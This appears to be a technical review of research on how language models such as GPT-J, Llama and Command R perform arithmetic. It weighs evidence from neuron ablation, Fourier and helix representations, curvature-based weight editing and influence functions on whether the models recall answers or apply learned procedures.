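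Models trained on a mixture of text and arithmetic did resemble GPT-J in how they responded to solved examples in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues trained models on sums mixed with Shakespeare, one solved example greatly raised accuracy, and further examples made no significant difference. GPT-J's accuracy on addition also jumped when the prompt included two examples. This supports the view that the examples mainly show a model what to do.

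Experiments with small models show that this kind of network can learn to add numbers it has never seen, that common small numbers can help it handle rare large ones, and that it can store exceptions alongside a rule. They can't show which of these happened in GPT-J.

A more direct test would vary the frequency of chosen numbers in ordinary pretraining text and measure arithmetic with those numbers. No published pretraining run appears to have done this. Fu and colleagues changed the contexts in which numbers appeared but kept their frequencies about the same, and the experiment with zero changed only the arithmetic that followed pretraining.

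Such a run could use pairs of neighbouring primes, such as 59 and 61. There are ten such pairs between 11 and 89 if no prime is used twice. A coin toss would decide which number in each pair to make ten times as common, so that neither size nor divisibility would systematically favour the common numbers. One version of the corpus could add the extra mentions in dates and page numbers, and another in written-out sums, to test whether seeing a number often helps a model calculate with it even without practice. For multiplication, the model would probably need more than a billion weights, since the smaller Pythia models did badly however common the numbers were. Starting with addition would take less compute.

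## Evidence from inside the model: stored answers, heuristics and digit-by-digit computation

If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal computations to test whether it uses recall, heuristics or a general procedure. Researchers who did this for GPT-J and several newer models found little sign that the models mainly recall stored answers, but they disagree about what the models do instead.

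### Neurons, activations and ablation

GPT-J processes text in 28 layers. For each token it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones (for example, from 23 to the equals sign), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes one number from the vector, called its activation, and adds its own fixed pattern to the vector, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

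A neuron may be active during a calculation without affecting the answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers ablate it by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, then check whether the answer changes. They can also patch it by replacing its activation with the one from another prompt. For example, they can run a model on "226 − 68 =" but give one neuron the activation it had for "21 + 17 =". If 38 becomes more probable, that neuron helps determine the answer.

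### Heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used patching on GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with operands up to 300 and no solved examples in the prompt. A few attention heads copied the operands and the operation to the final token, where the MLPs in roughly the second half of the network produced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, about 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right when the researchers held the rest at their average activation.

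To find out what these neurons do, the researchers recorded each one's activation for every pair of operands and compared the pairs that activated it most with the pairs that fit a simple rule, such as "the result lies between 240 and 270", "the first operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5" or "the two operands are equal". A neuron counted as following a rule if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation followed at least one rule. The threshold is easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all pairs have an even first operand, for example, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%.

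An invented example shows how such rules can add up to an answer. For 197 + 68 = 265, suppose four neurons are active, and each adds one point to every number that fits its rule:

| Possible answer | Between 250 and 280 | 6 in the tens place | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 255 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 260 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
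| **265** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 275 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No other number gets 4 points. If someone ablated the neuron for the tens place, 255, 265 and 275 would be tied, and the model would make errors of exactly 10.

When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for all the rules that fit a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every saved copy they tested, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. There is therefore no sign that the model first recalled answers and later switched to heuristics.

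Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors don't seem to come from a shortage of heuristics, though the evidence is weak. The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but these neurons raised the probability of the correct answer slightly less. The sample was small, and the comparison didn't consider how common the operands were, so it doesn't directly test whether models fail on rare operands because few heuristics cover them.

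The method could also miss some stored answers. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their average effect over a sample of problems, and a neuron that matters for only one sum would have almost no average effect. The chosen neurons reproduce most of the model's behaviour without recall, so recall can't explain most of the correct answers, but a model could still recall a few well-known sums. The evidence is also thinner for GPT-J, because the researchers looked for the mechanism in problems that the model solved, and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions and 46% of the multiplications right in this setting.

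### Numbers as waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in terms of waves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of held-out sums correctly. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. These changes rose and fell regularly along the number line, mostly with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other waves, with much longer periods, favoured all numbers of roughly the right size.

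Their example is 15 + 93 = 108. A wave with period 2 favours all even numbers, and one with period 10 favours 98, 108, 118 and so on. If the four fast waves are equally strong, their total for a possible answer n is

s(n) = cos(2π(n − 108)/2) + cos(2π(n − 108)/2.5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/10)

This gives 4 for 108, about −0.7 for 107 and 109, 0.8 for 110 and 0 for 113. But it also gives 4 for 98 and 118, because all four waves repeat every ten numbers. Distinguishing 108 from 98 and 118 requires the slow waves, which only have to be accurate to within about 5.

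Zhou and colleagues then removed the slow or fast waves from different parts of the network, with the following effects on accuracy (%):

| | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without slow waves | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Without fast waves | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

With slow waves removed from its MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. With fast waves removed from its attention heads, its errors were smaller than 6. The model therefore uses slow waves to approximate the answer and fast waves to get the exact number.

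The fast waves come from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same network from random weights on the sums alone, it developed no fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached 54.0% when trained this way, but 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. An embedding belongs to a single number, so it can't store the sum of two. The small model must have gained a better way of representing numbers from pretraining, rather than memorized sums.

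Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A cosine and sine with the same period give a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and adding the linear term a stretches the circle into a helix. When they replaced GPT-J's vector for an operand with this approximation, it worked almost as well as the original.

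To add 23 and 18, the model would turn each hand by the amount for the second number:

| Period of the dial | Position for 23 | Position for 18 | Position for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | 23 | 18 | 41 |

These positions, together with the straight line for overall size, give 41. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the operands' helices to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, which later MLPs turn into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the helices, but they suggest that the network uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

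The straight line in GPT-J's number vectors is too imprecise for accurate addition, though adding along a line would seem simpler. The researchers fitted a line that explained 99.7% of the variance in these vectors, then used it to add. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

### Why GPT-J's answers are often off by ten

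GPT-J got 19.5% of the two-digit additions wrong in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the units digits required a carry, so missed carries don't explain them.

Waves explain these errors better, because the high-frequency waves all give the same score to numbers that are 10 apart. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in models they couldn't examine internally. When the prompt contained no solved examples, all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of PaLM 2's.

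Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the greater number of low answers to a general preference for smaller numbers in GPT-J's final scores. They think this preference also explains why the model usually makes its mistakes on larger operands. If so, it may account for part of the gap in addition accuracy between common and rare operands, since larger numbers are rarer. The preference could itself result from frequency, because a model trained to predict text learns that small numbers are more common, but the researchers didn't test where it comes from. It could lower accuracy on rarer numbers even if the model never recalled a sum.

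### Separate neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons that respond to one column of a problem, using three-digit additions and subtractions without carries. A units neuron, for example, behaves alike for 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column. To test these neurons, it ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573, with only the last digit taken from 773.

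For addition, the swap changed the answer in exactly this way in 33–69% of cases in Llama 3 8B, depending on the column, in 44–54% in OLMo 2 7B, and in only 15–34% in the much larger Llama 3 70B. These models have one token for each three-digit number, so the separation into digits doesn't come from the tokenizer. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, the study found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, a smaller one for the tens digit and none for the units digit.

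Carries seem to depend on a different mechanism. In the study, swapping in units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, tended to change the answer from 578 to 572 instead of 582. The new units digit mostly appeared without the carry.

Anthropic studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how internal features, patterns of activity with an interpretable meaning, influence one another. According to *Modular Arithmetic*'s summary of the 2025 results, one pathway estimates the rough size of a sum while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 would leave only 95. The results were reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to ht0324's review of that paper, one feature works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to operands ending in 6 and 9 and promoting answers ending in 5. Such an entry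 is memorized in a sense, but it helps with every sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, including sums the model has never seen.

### Where the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, while Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied both models, conclude that models have only a collection of heuristics. They differ partly in how they describe what they found. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a particular last digit can be built from waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. *Modular Arithmetic* shows a similar overlap between heuristics and digit groups in a small sample of neurons from Llama 3 8B. One neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to the units group.

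Some of the disagreement is factual, though. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons whose rules don't fit periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, such as a rule for results divisible by 8. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations of GPT-J's most important neurons with versions built from those four periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so other patterns may account for the rest. They also found that the helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

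The studies also differ on how many neurons are involved. In GPT-J, 1% of neurons were enough for 80% of the problems, which is close to the 1.5% per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed for Llama 3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* assigned about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of the same Llama model to one of its digit groups. It selected neurons that respond to a digit, whether or not the answer depends on them, so its groups probably include many that aren't necessary.

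The two accounts are harder to reconcile on carries. Adding 18 to 23 on a dial with period 100 gives 41 without a separate carry, but separate groups for units and tens need some way to pass the carry from one to the other. GPT-J may simply work differently from Llama. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so results for two-digit sums may not apply to longer ones.

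Much less is known about multiplication, where the 2022 study found its largest performance gaps. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the information the model needed than a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues did find heuristic neurons for multiplication, but Llama 3 8B needed 20 attention heads for it, compared with six for each of the other operations. None of these studies compared the mechanisms for common and rare operands. Their results are evidence against recall as the main method, but they don't explain why GPT-J is better at multiplying by 24 than by 23.

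### Are rare numbers represented less precisely?

Some arithmetic errors come from imprecise number embeddings. If rare numbers had less precise embeddings, frequency could affect accuracy even without any recall of answers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* measured this precision with a probe that uses the wave pattern in an embedding to identify the number. For most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, the probe identified nearly all the numbers from 0 to 999, including ones left out of the probe's training.

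The paper then measured what share of the models' arithmetic errors involved an operand that the probe had misread. For addition, the share was 21–41% in three OLMo 2 models and 1–8% in three Llama 3 models. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because the more numbers a probe misreads, the more errors will involve one of them by chance.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition test used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one of these that could appear as an operand. It appeared in 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. Since the model got 2.6% of all additions wrong, it must have failed on about 30% of additions with 4 as an operand. The subtraction test showed no such excess, with misread numbers appearing in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

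Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Most of the errors remained. OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the general pattern. Its embeddings show little sign of waves and the probe read them poorly, but the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may represent numbers in another way, or form a more regular pattern in later layers.

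The four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B don't suggest that rare numbers have less precise embeddings. Two of them, 0 and 4, are surely among the most common numbers in any corpus, and only 977 is clearly rare. The paper didn't count how often numbers occur, and four examples are too few to establish a pattern. The OLMo 2 models would allow a better test, because the probe misread more of their numbers and their training data is public. An advantage for common numbers could also arise in later layers, which this probe doesn't examine.

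### Removing the weights that memorized text depends on

Another way to look for memorized arithmetic is to damage a model's memory and see whether its arithmetic gets worse. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 7B. Their method uses the curvature of the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Curvature is high in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes predictions much worse. The method averages curvature over many texts, so directions that many texts depend on have high curvature. A direction that helps the model recite a single passage may matter a great deal for that passage, but the average loss is almost flat in that direction.

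The researchers edited the model as follows:

1. They ran it on about 20 million tokens and recorded what went into certain weight matrices and how changes in their output would affect the loss.
2. They used these records to split each matrix into components and ranked the components by estimated curvature.
3. They kept the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

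They edited only two matrices in the MLP of each of three layers, and didn't retrain the model afterwards. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Task | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions about a text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a text | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

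The edit seems to damage calculation in particular. In a GSM8K problem about sheep, both versions of the model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model then added these to get 260, while the edited one wrote the same steps but got 220. On a harder multiple-choice test, the edited model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

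The tasks in the table differ in length, so their scores alone don't show that arithmetic is much less memorized than recited text. To count as reciting a passage from the corpus, the model had to reproduce 48 tokens exactly, and it did so for 3.4% of the passages after the edit. If errors were independent, that would mean it got about 93% of individual tokens right. The same calculation gives about 80% for famous quotations, where the model had to produce only eight tokens. A sum may depend on a single token, so a fall to about 70% on arithmetic could represent damage as severe as the damage to recitation.

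Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic ability. A model of this size may have memorized the sums, or exact calculation may depend on directions in the weights that the model uses for little else. Such directions would look flat on average even if they were part of a sophisticated method. The edit doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes directions that few texts depend on, whether or not they store answers.

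Their results for facts suggest a way to test whether the model stores sums as it stores facts. The edit hardly affected the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company CEOs, among the least common, fell by 78%. The ordering by frequency was only approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model. If the model stores sums in the same way, then among sums with operands of similar size, the edit should do the most damage to those that are rare in the corpus. Researchers could also try sums with operands so long that the model could have memorized only a tiny fraction of them. If the edit damaged those just as badly, stored answers couldn't be the main explanation.

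For now, the digit swaps favour the second explanation, at least for addition and subtraction, because *Modular Arithmetic* also tested OLMo 2 7B. In about half of the cases, replacing the neurons for one column changed only the digit in that column of the answer. This is what we would expect if specialized parts of the network each worked out one digit, and it's hard to see how it would happen if the model had retrieved the whole answer from memory.

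## Tracing answers to training documents with influence functions

Studies of a model's internals can show how it adds two numbers, but not which training documents it learned this from. Researchers investigate this with data attribution, which estimates how an output would change if a particular document had been given more or less weight in training. If a model recalls that 23 × 18 = 414, its answer should depend mostly on pages that state this product, whereas if it uses a general procedure, its answer should depend about as much on pages that multiply other numbers.

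The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model's answers is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but this takes too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining just to check its attributions. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from the finished model with influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s.

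### The influence formula

Training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss L over the N documents in the corpus. Suppose that one document z gets a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimize

(1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

The influence of z on an output f is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

Influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

For a language model, f is usually the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. The factors do the following:

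- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which the weights should move to predict the document better.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves. It turns the document's push into an actual movement, which is small in directions where the rest of the corpus holds the weights firmly in place and large where it doesn't.
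- ∇f(θ) describes how the answer's log-probability changes as the weights move.

An invented model with one weight shows the calculation. The weight sets the probability p that the model continues "23 × 18 =" with 414, through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The corpus has 100 pages, of which 80 give 414 and 20 give 424, so training settles on p = 0.8. For a page with the right answer, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) = −0.2. The Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16, and the gradient of log p is 1 − p = 0.2. The influence is therefore

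−0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25

One more copy of the page adds a weight of 1/100, so log p should rise by 0.0025. Retraining on all 101 pages would give p = 81/101, which raises log p by 0.00247. For a page with the wrong answer, the gradient is +0.8 and the influence is −1, so another copy would lower log p by about 0.01.

A single page has very little influence when the answer it gives is very common. If 9,900 of 10,000 pages gave 414, another correct page would raise log p by only about one millionth, even though the model had learned the answer entirely from such pages. Counterfactual memorization is low for frequently repeated text for the same reason.

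### Approximating the curvature of a large model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. With 7 billion weights, that makes about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works as follows:

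1. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own, much smaller block of the matrix. Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP layers and held the attention weights fixed.
2. It builds each block from two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together.
3. This gives a set of directions in the space of weights but only a rough estimate of the curvature along each. EK-FAC therefore measures the curvature along every direction again, using sampled text.

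A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its full block would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. The two small matrices together have about 285 million entries, and the correction adds 67 million. Merullo and colleagues used the same two kinds of information to edit OLMo 2.

Calculating a gradient for every document is the remaining step that takes the most compute. For a whole corpus, it would take as much as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues saved compute by calculating each gradient once and comparing it with many questions at the same time, but could still search only part of the corpus. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC as a compromise between compute and accuracy, again only for MLP layers.

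The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which never happens with large models. Grosse and colleagues explain that it instead estimates what would happen if the finished model were adjusted to predict the document slightly better while its weights and other predictions stayed close to what they were. EK-FAC estimated this effect about as accurately as a much slower method. But they expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. A page of sums that helped a model develop its method of addition early in training could therefore get a low score, because the finished model has little left to learn from it.

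### Famous quotations and a word problem

Influence scores are evidence against recall only if they would detect recall when it occurs. Grosse and colleagues tested this with six famous passages that a model could complete from memory, including the Gettysburg Address. For each one, the highest-ranked training sequences contained the passage itself.

They also traced a GSM8K problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million weights, the example they show is a legal text about the clips that hold a lift in place. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of how many friends people have on average. The larger model seems to have drawn on similar reasoning and the smaller one on shared words. But this is only one problem, and the researchers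 skipped some top-ranked sequences that merely repeated words such as "add".

No single training sequence dominated the influence on the answers they examined, although the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence in a model with 22 billion weights. Phrase order also mattered. A text about the first US president had almost no influence on the answer to a question about him if Washington's name came before the description instead of after it. If the same holds for arithmetic, a page stating that 414 is 23 times 18 would hardly help a model complete "23 × 18 =", but Razeghi and colleagues would still count it as a co-occurrence of operand and answer.

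### One hundred questions for each model

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to arithmetic in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025). They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 and 35 billion weights, pretrained on the same corpus. They drew six documents of 512 tokens from each batch of training data, for a total of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

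| Type of question | 7B model | 35B model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 20 | None | (7 − 4) × 7 |
| Slope of a line through two points | 20 | The same 20 | (93, 28) and (74, 47) |
| Linear equations | None | 20 | 5x + 21 = 91 |
| Factual | 40 | 40 | The height of the tallest mountain |
| Control | 20 | 20 | The slope of a line whose slope the question has just given |

The control questions resemble the others but need neither calculation nor recall, because the prompt contains the answer. Half imitate the mathematical questions, and half imitate the factual ones, for example by asking about the tallest mountain on an invented planet. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions. Half of the factual questions were ones that the model got wrong.

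For every question, the researchers ranked all 5 million documents by their estimated effect on the log-probability of the model's entire response, including the steps. They divided each score by the response's information content (the negative natural logarithm of its probability) to compare long and short responses. In a blog post on the project, Ruis and colleagues report that the lead researcher had expected the models to rely on answers that appeared in their training data.

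### Whether the same documents help with different numbers

If a model recalls each step, (7 − 4) × 7 and (5 − 3) × 12 should depend on different documents. If it uses a procedure, a document that helps with one should also help with the other. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the documents' scores for every pair of questions. Twenty questions of one type form 190 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs had a higher correlation than any pairing of a question of that type with one that required no reasoning.

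| Task | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 | 0.95 |

Factual questions hardly correlated with one another, averaging 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model, while slope questions averaged 0.32 for the 7B model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that many documents contribute knowledge of a procedure. For linear equations, however, they attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities. They also found no sign that documents helped across different types of mathematical question.

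Part of the correlation comes from layout. In the 35B model, two slope questions whose written steps were identical except for the numbers correlated at 0.89. In the 7B model, two slope questions with the same answer, −22, correlated at only 0.55, apparently because one response had fewer line breaks. The control questions don't fully rule out this explanation, since their responses are usually shorter and worded differently from real solutions.

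A response to (7 − 4) × 7 consists mostly of phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and only a few tokens state the results 3 and 21. A document could raise the probability of the whole response by making the phrases more likely, without affecting the arithmetic. The correlations are therefore good evidence that models learn from many documents how to set out a solution, but weaker evidence about how they find that 7 − 4 is 3. Scoring only the tokens that contain results would test the arithmetic more directly.

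### Documents that contain the answers

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. They searched with keywords and a larger model, Command R+, and checked the matches by hand. For mathematical questions, they also accepted separate documents that together contained the answers to all the steps.

| | 7B, factual | 7B, mathematical | 35B, factual | 35B, mathematical |
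|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents (%) | 55 | 7.4 | 30 | 0 |
| Documents found with an answer (for mathematics, to at least one step) | 73 | 43 | 17 | 7 |
| Of these, documents in the top 1,000 | 35 | 9 | 15 | 4 |

The 7.4% comes from just two arithmetic questions. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the percentage seems to be calculated from a different total, but either figure is far from the one for factual questions.

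The sample did contain answers to some of the arithmetic steps, in documents ranked outside the top 500. The researchers found such documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For one question, they found the complete answer in two documents, ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second was among the documents with the most negative influence.

Looking only at the top 500 exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A page with the equation 4 + 5 = 9 ranked 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2, which is still in the top 0.05%. In the 7B model, 21% of the documents with an answer to a step were in the top 1,000, compared with 48% of those with a factual answer. Both shares are probably inflated, because the counts seem to include documents that the researchers found by searching the top ranks.

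A high rank doesn't show that the model used the answer, either. A page of exercises on the order of operations includes 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But the same page was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so most of its influence must have come from something other than that subtraction, probably the way it sets out its solutions.

The one-weight example also suggests that any one page stating that 7 − 4 is 3 would have almost no influence, even if the model had memorized the fact, because so many pages must state it. Pages with very common facts can still rank high. Those with the height of Mount Everest came 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th for the question about the tallest mountain. But a model is probably even more certain of 7 − 4, and the result is a smaller part of its response. So the low ranks of pages with the right answer are only moderate evidence against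 recall of small sums. The digit swaps inside Llama and OLMo models are more direct evidence, although they concern three-digit numbers.

### Code and worked solutions

The top-ranked documents for the slope questions provide the clearest evidence that the models learned a procedure. One is a short JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1, and another is a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. The researchers found seven different documents that calculate a slope in code and 13 that give the equation. A formula without numbers can't supply the answer to a particular question, so the models must have learned something more general from it. They may well have memorized the formula, but they still had to apply it to the numbers in the question.

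For two-step arithmetic, Command R+ labelled how each question related to each of its top 500 documents, 10,000 pairs in all. It could give a pair several labels. It labelled 4,691 pairs as similar operations on quite different numbers, such as much larger ones, and 2,246 as similar operations on similar numbers. These counts fit the idea that the particular numbers matter little, though most arithmetic in any corpus will involve numbers other than those in the question.

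Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared in the top 50 for mathematical questions about 50 times as often as in the whole sample for the 7B model, and 62 times as often for the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues take this and similar results for other code as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, and in the rankings for control questions that required no mathematics. Code clearly has a strong effect on responses of this kind, but these rankings don't show that adding more code to the corpus would make a model calculate better.

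### How much the models depend on single documents

A model that recalls an answer should depend heavily on a few documents. Ruis and colleagues found that documents usually had less influence per nat on mathematical responses than on factual ones, and that this influence varied less from question to question. They conclude that the models draw on a broader set of documents when reasoning.

The control questions weaken this argument. They required no recall from training, yet documents had more influence on them than on the mathematical questions, and that influence varied more. High influence per nat is therefore not specific to recall.

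In the 35B model, the highest-ranked documents also accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which is surprising. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also say noise could be the cause. For the slope question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was about a 1946 lunar eclipse.

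The two models learned from the same corpus, but their document rankings had an average correlation of only 0.02 on the 36 questions that both received. Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model relies on very different documents. Noise in the scores could also contribute to the low correlation, since irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings. The slope formulas ranked high in both models, so that finding is less sensitive to noise than the ranking of any single page.

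### Rare documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues discuss another explanation of their results that would reverse their conclusion. The models may rely on documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens contains almost none of them. The documents that ranked high would then be relatively unimportant, and in a search of the whole corpus, documents containing the answers might rank highest.

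They consider this unlikely for several reasons. The top-ranked documents are clearly relevant, and the sample contains the answers to many steps, but these answers don't rank high. The correlations between questions are highly significant, and the control questions mostly don't show them. It would also be strange for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, which is some of the simplest mathematics.

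The last reason is convincing for two-step arithmetic, where the numbers range from 0 to 20. If the corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would be 0.25% of it. A step that appeared in 1,000 documents would then have a 92% chance of being in the sample, and simple subtractions such as 7 − 4 surely appear far more often. But a step that appeared in 100 documents would have only a 22% chance. For the slope questions and linear equations, which use numbers up to 100, the researchers found only three answers to steps outside the top 500. So for these tasks they can't argue that the answers were available but had little influence.

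The statistical significance of the correlations adds little evidence, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.001 would be significant. The sampled documents could also affect the wording of two solutions in similar ways while the model recalls the numbers from documents outside the sample.

### Other limits of the study

The scores cover only the MLP layers, so the rankings could miss documents that mainly taught the attention heads to copy the operands.

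The researchers also estimated the influence of pretraining documents only, although fine-tuned models wrote the responses. Some of the models' habits in setting out solutions may come from the fine-tuning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), which also ignored attention, applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics problems and easy programming tasks improved reasoning in both areas.

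The scores measure how much a document makes a response more probable, whether or not the response is correct. For one of the slope questions in the blog post, both models wrote reasonable steps but gave an answer with the wrong sign. A document that made either response more likely would still have positive influence.

Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the models answered at least 80% of 100 test questions correctly. To reach that level, they limited the size of the numbers and excluded fractions, and for arithmetic and linear equations they allowed only positive answers. A model may well use a procedure on tasks where it succeeds and a less reliable method on tasks where it fails.

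All this depends on the influence scores being roughly right. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain text matching does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. The scores therefore need checking against actual retraining.

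### A shared procedure and unequal accuracy

These results are compatible with the 2022 study. Razeghi and colleagues measured how well GPT-J performed with different numbers and found that it was far more accurate with frequent ones. Ruis and colleagues traced where models learn a method and found that they learn from documents that show how to solve a problem, whatever numbers those documents contain. A model can learn a procedure from many documents and still carry it out less reliably when the numbers are rare.

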